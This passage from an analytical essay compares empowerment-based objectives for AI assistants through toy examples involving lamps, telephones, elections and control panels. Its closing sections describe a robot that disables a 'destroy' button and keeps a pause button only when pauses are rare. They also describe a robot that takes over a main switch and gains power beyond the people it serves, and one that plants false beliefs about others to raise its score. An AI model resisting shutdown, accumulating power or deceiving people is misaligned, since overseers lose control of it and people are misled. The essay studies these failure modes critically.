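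This result depends on the designer's choice of ζ and of the list of goals. With ζ below about 1.76, X scores higher than Y. X also scores higher, with an aggregate of 0, if each person's goals concern only their own lamp, because each then has two goals that they can reach for certain. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list of goals can distort the measure, for instance if it contains many variations of one goal and few of another.

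Heitzig and Potham prove that if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gain to k others who had 1 bit each can make up for taking away one person's last bit. With ξ = 1, which they chose in their earlier paper, this protects a person against the gains of only one other. If one person in a group of 101 with 1 bit each drops to 0, a gain of less than 0.015 bits for each of the other hundred makes up for it. To protect one person against the gains of eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33. At that level, almost any improvement for the worst-off would outweigh everything else. They concede that some of their axioms may look extreme and defend them with the idea of minimal individual rights.

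### Would the assistant install a telephone?

A telephone would help the two people with the matching buttons, as it helped the two friends, but joint empowerment would again stay the same. Independent-choice empowerment wouldn't change either, because its definition makes them choose separately even if they have a telephone. An assistant that maximises either measure has no reason to spend anything on one.

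To change that, we have to model talking as an action. Let the first person say one of eight words in the first step, and let both people press their buttons in the second. Three details then affect the result:

- People have to be able to respond to what they hear. If both fix their whole sequence of actions in advance, the call can't influence the second person's choice, and the telephone is still worth nothing.
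- If they can respond and only the machine's setting counts as the outcome, independent-choice empowerment rises from under 1.6 bits to 3. The assistant now has a reason to install the telephone. Joint empowerment is still 3.
- If the words also count as part of the outcome, joint empowerment rises to 6 bits, and independent-choice empowerment to between 4.5 and 4.6. But these figures are the same if the second person never listens. Once the outcome includes the word, a setting that the two people agreed on by telephone adds no information, because the word already gives it away.

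An assistant that maximises joint empowerment therefore either ignores the telephone or values it as a device for making noises.

Individual power, by contrast, can rise when people get a telephone. In their earlier paper, Heitzig and Potham say they want the metric to reward a robot for improving human coordination and sharing information. Suppose the robot predicts that, if the two people have a telephone, a coin toss will decide each day which of them names a setting or "off", and the other will go along with it. Each person then gets the outcome they want with probability ½ + ½ × ⅛ = 9/16. With eight possible goals, each person's power rises from 0.15 bits to 1.34, and the aggregate rises from −0.85 to 0.34. With private switches, the aggregate is 0 even for the most favourable list of goals.

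The improvement comes entirely from the robot's model of how people behave. If the model doesn't predict that they will use the telephone to agree, the score doesn't change.

The same reliance on predicted behaviour creates a risk that the robot will give people false beliefs about one another if this helps them reach more goals, as Heitzig and Potham warn. If two people at the lock each believe that the other will never press, neither has a reason to try, so the lock never opens and each has 0 bits. If the robot tells each of them that the other always presses, both will press whenever they want it open, and each has 0.32 bits. The message is false, since each presses only half the time, but it raises the score as much as the truth would. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for any gap between what people expect others to do and what the robot predicts those others will do.

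### Should the objective include groups?

An aggregate of individual powers can stay the same when people lose control of something they could only control together. In the exclusive-or example, a light is on when exactly one of two people presses their button. If the other person presses half the time, neither person can make either result more likely, so each has −1 bit. If the assistant disconnects both buttons and sets the light by a coin toss, each person still has −1 bit and the aggregate is still −2. The change doesn't lower the score of an assistant that maximises the aggregate, although the pair's joint empowerment has fallen from 1 bit to 0.

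The problem grows with the size of the group. Suppose a little over a million people vote on two options, and each voter is equally likely to want either. Any one person's vote decides about 8 in 10,000 elections. With ζ = 2, each voter has 0.0023 bits more than if a coin toss replaced the election. With ξ = 1, the aggregate also falls by 0.0023 bits if the assistant abolishes the vote, so a tiny gain elsewhere could outweigh the loss, even though the voters' joint empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.

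Heitzig and Potham mention an alternative in which groups also have power of their own. Under that alternative, the electorate would have 1 bit, because it could bring about either result for certain. With the coin toss it would have −1 bit, so the assistant would calculate a loss of 2 bits instead of 0.0023.

An individualist could reply that the example leaves out what makes elections valuable. If everyone's wishes are independent and evenly split, about half the voters get what they want whether they vote or toss a coin, but real electorates lean one way. Suppose three voters in five want the same option, but the robot doesn't know which. Any given voter then gets the result they want with probability 0.6, and has log₂(2 × 0.6²) = −0.47 bits. If a coin toss replaces the election, each voter loses 0.53 bits, and the aggregate reflects the full loss. On this view, the mistake is to treat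 people's goals as independent, and no group term is needed.

That repair works for the election, but the repaired measure no longer captures who decides. A resident who has no vote but shares the electorate's opinions also gets the preferred result with probability 0.6, and so has the same −0.47 bits. The repair also doesn't solve the problem with the light, because two people with independent goals still have no more individual power with their buttons than with a coin. This is an argument for a group term, at least for decisions that people can only make collectively.

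A group term would require someone to choose which groups count, and 30 people can form more than a billion. A group's power also doesn't measure whether its members could agree on a plan. Using the group term alone would bring back option Z, where the pair has 3 bits and one of its members has no control. I think it makes most sense to add the term to the individual figures, not replace them, and to limit it to groups that already have a way of deciding, such as an electorate or a housing cooperative.

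### Options that nobody wants

All three capacity objectives count outcomes without asking whether anyone cares about them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove how badly this can go for one person. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and the robot can make one of two interfaces work:

- A board with seven on-off toggles, none of which matters to any of the goals. At each step the person can flip one toggle or do nothing, so there are 8³ = 512 possible histories and the capacity is 9 bits.
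- Controls that let the person reach any one of the four goals, at any of the three steps. Counting the option of never reaching one, there are 13 histories and the capacity is 3.70 bits.

A robot that maximises capacity chooses the toggles, and the person can't reach any goal. A difference in capacity remains even if only the final state counts, because the board gives 64 outcomes, or 6 bits, and the useful controls give five, or 2.32 bits.

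The mistake adds across two people. If each had a board, their joint empowerment over the three steps would be 18 bits, compared with 7.40 bits if they had useful controls for separate sets of goals.

Capacity also doesn't depend on which button does what. Suppose in option Y someone secretly rewires the second person's panel so that no button matches its label. Each setting still has a pair of buttons that produces it, so joint empowerment is still 3 bits, and independent-choice empowerment doesn't change either. But if the two people agree on setting 4 and both press the button marked 4, the machine stays off. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a similar result for goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. In their example, a working interface and a scrambled one both give 0.9 bits, although the person reaches their goal nine times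 in ten with the first and never with the second.

These cases are deliberately extreme. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues tested how far the measures differ in ordinary conditions by generating 1,000 random worlds of 50 states each, with eight actions and five outcomes, and treating every outcome as a goal. They compared capacity with a quantity that always rises with individual power. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.58, so the two measures ordered roughly four out of five pairs of states the same way. They note that the test favours agreement because the worlds contain no useless toggles or scrambled controls.

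People also make mistakes, which capacity does not account for. Heitzig and Potham model a person who is most likely to choose the option they want but sometimes picks another. If β measures the person's accuracy, the robot offers about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options. For β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19, whereas a robot that maximises capacity adds options without limit. Even 19 seems too many to me, because this person would pick the intended option only about 53 percent of the time. With the eight settings of option Z, they would succeed 74 percent of the time and have 2.14 bits instead of 3.

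Measuring goals only helps if the list of goals is a good one. Heitzig and Potham also consider counting every possible state of the world as a goal, which avoids the need for a list. Every arrangement of the seven toggles would then be something the person might want, so the robot would have a reason to build the board again. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that a robot could also exploit the way its designers chose the list, and they don't claim that any of their three measures is a safe objective by itself.

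### What the assistant keeps for itself

None of the four objectives, applied to the two people, depends on control that the assistant holds but doesn't use. If the assistant takes over the caretaker's main switch and plans to leave the power on, the two people keep their 2 bits, so the takeover doesn't lower the assistant's score. Heitzig and Potham accept that their robot may gain more power than the people it serves, for example by doing research that only it can understand. They consider it debatable whether this is a problem if the people's power also grows.

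One proposal is to make the robot plan for the possibility that it will break down or start acting against people. If it assumes a 1 percent chance that it will cut the electricity, a person who wants their lamp on succeeds 99 percent of the time, and their power drops from 1 bit to 0.986. This small loss gives the robot a reason to hand the switch over if doing so has no downside.

Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Both give the person an extra choice, but pausing the robot removes its help temporarily, while destroying it removes that help permanently. In most cases the robot disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects the person to use it too often or considers its help too valuable. In one of their simulations, the person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help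 and 90 without it. The robot then keeps the pause button enabled only if it expects the person to press it in fewer than about one step in eleven.
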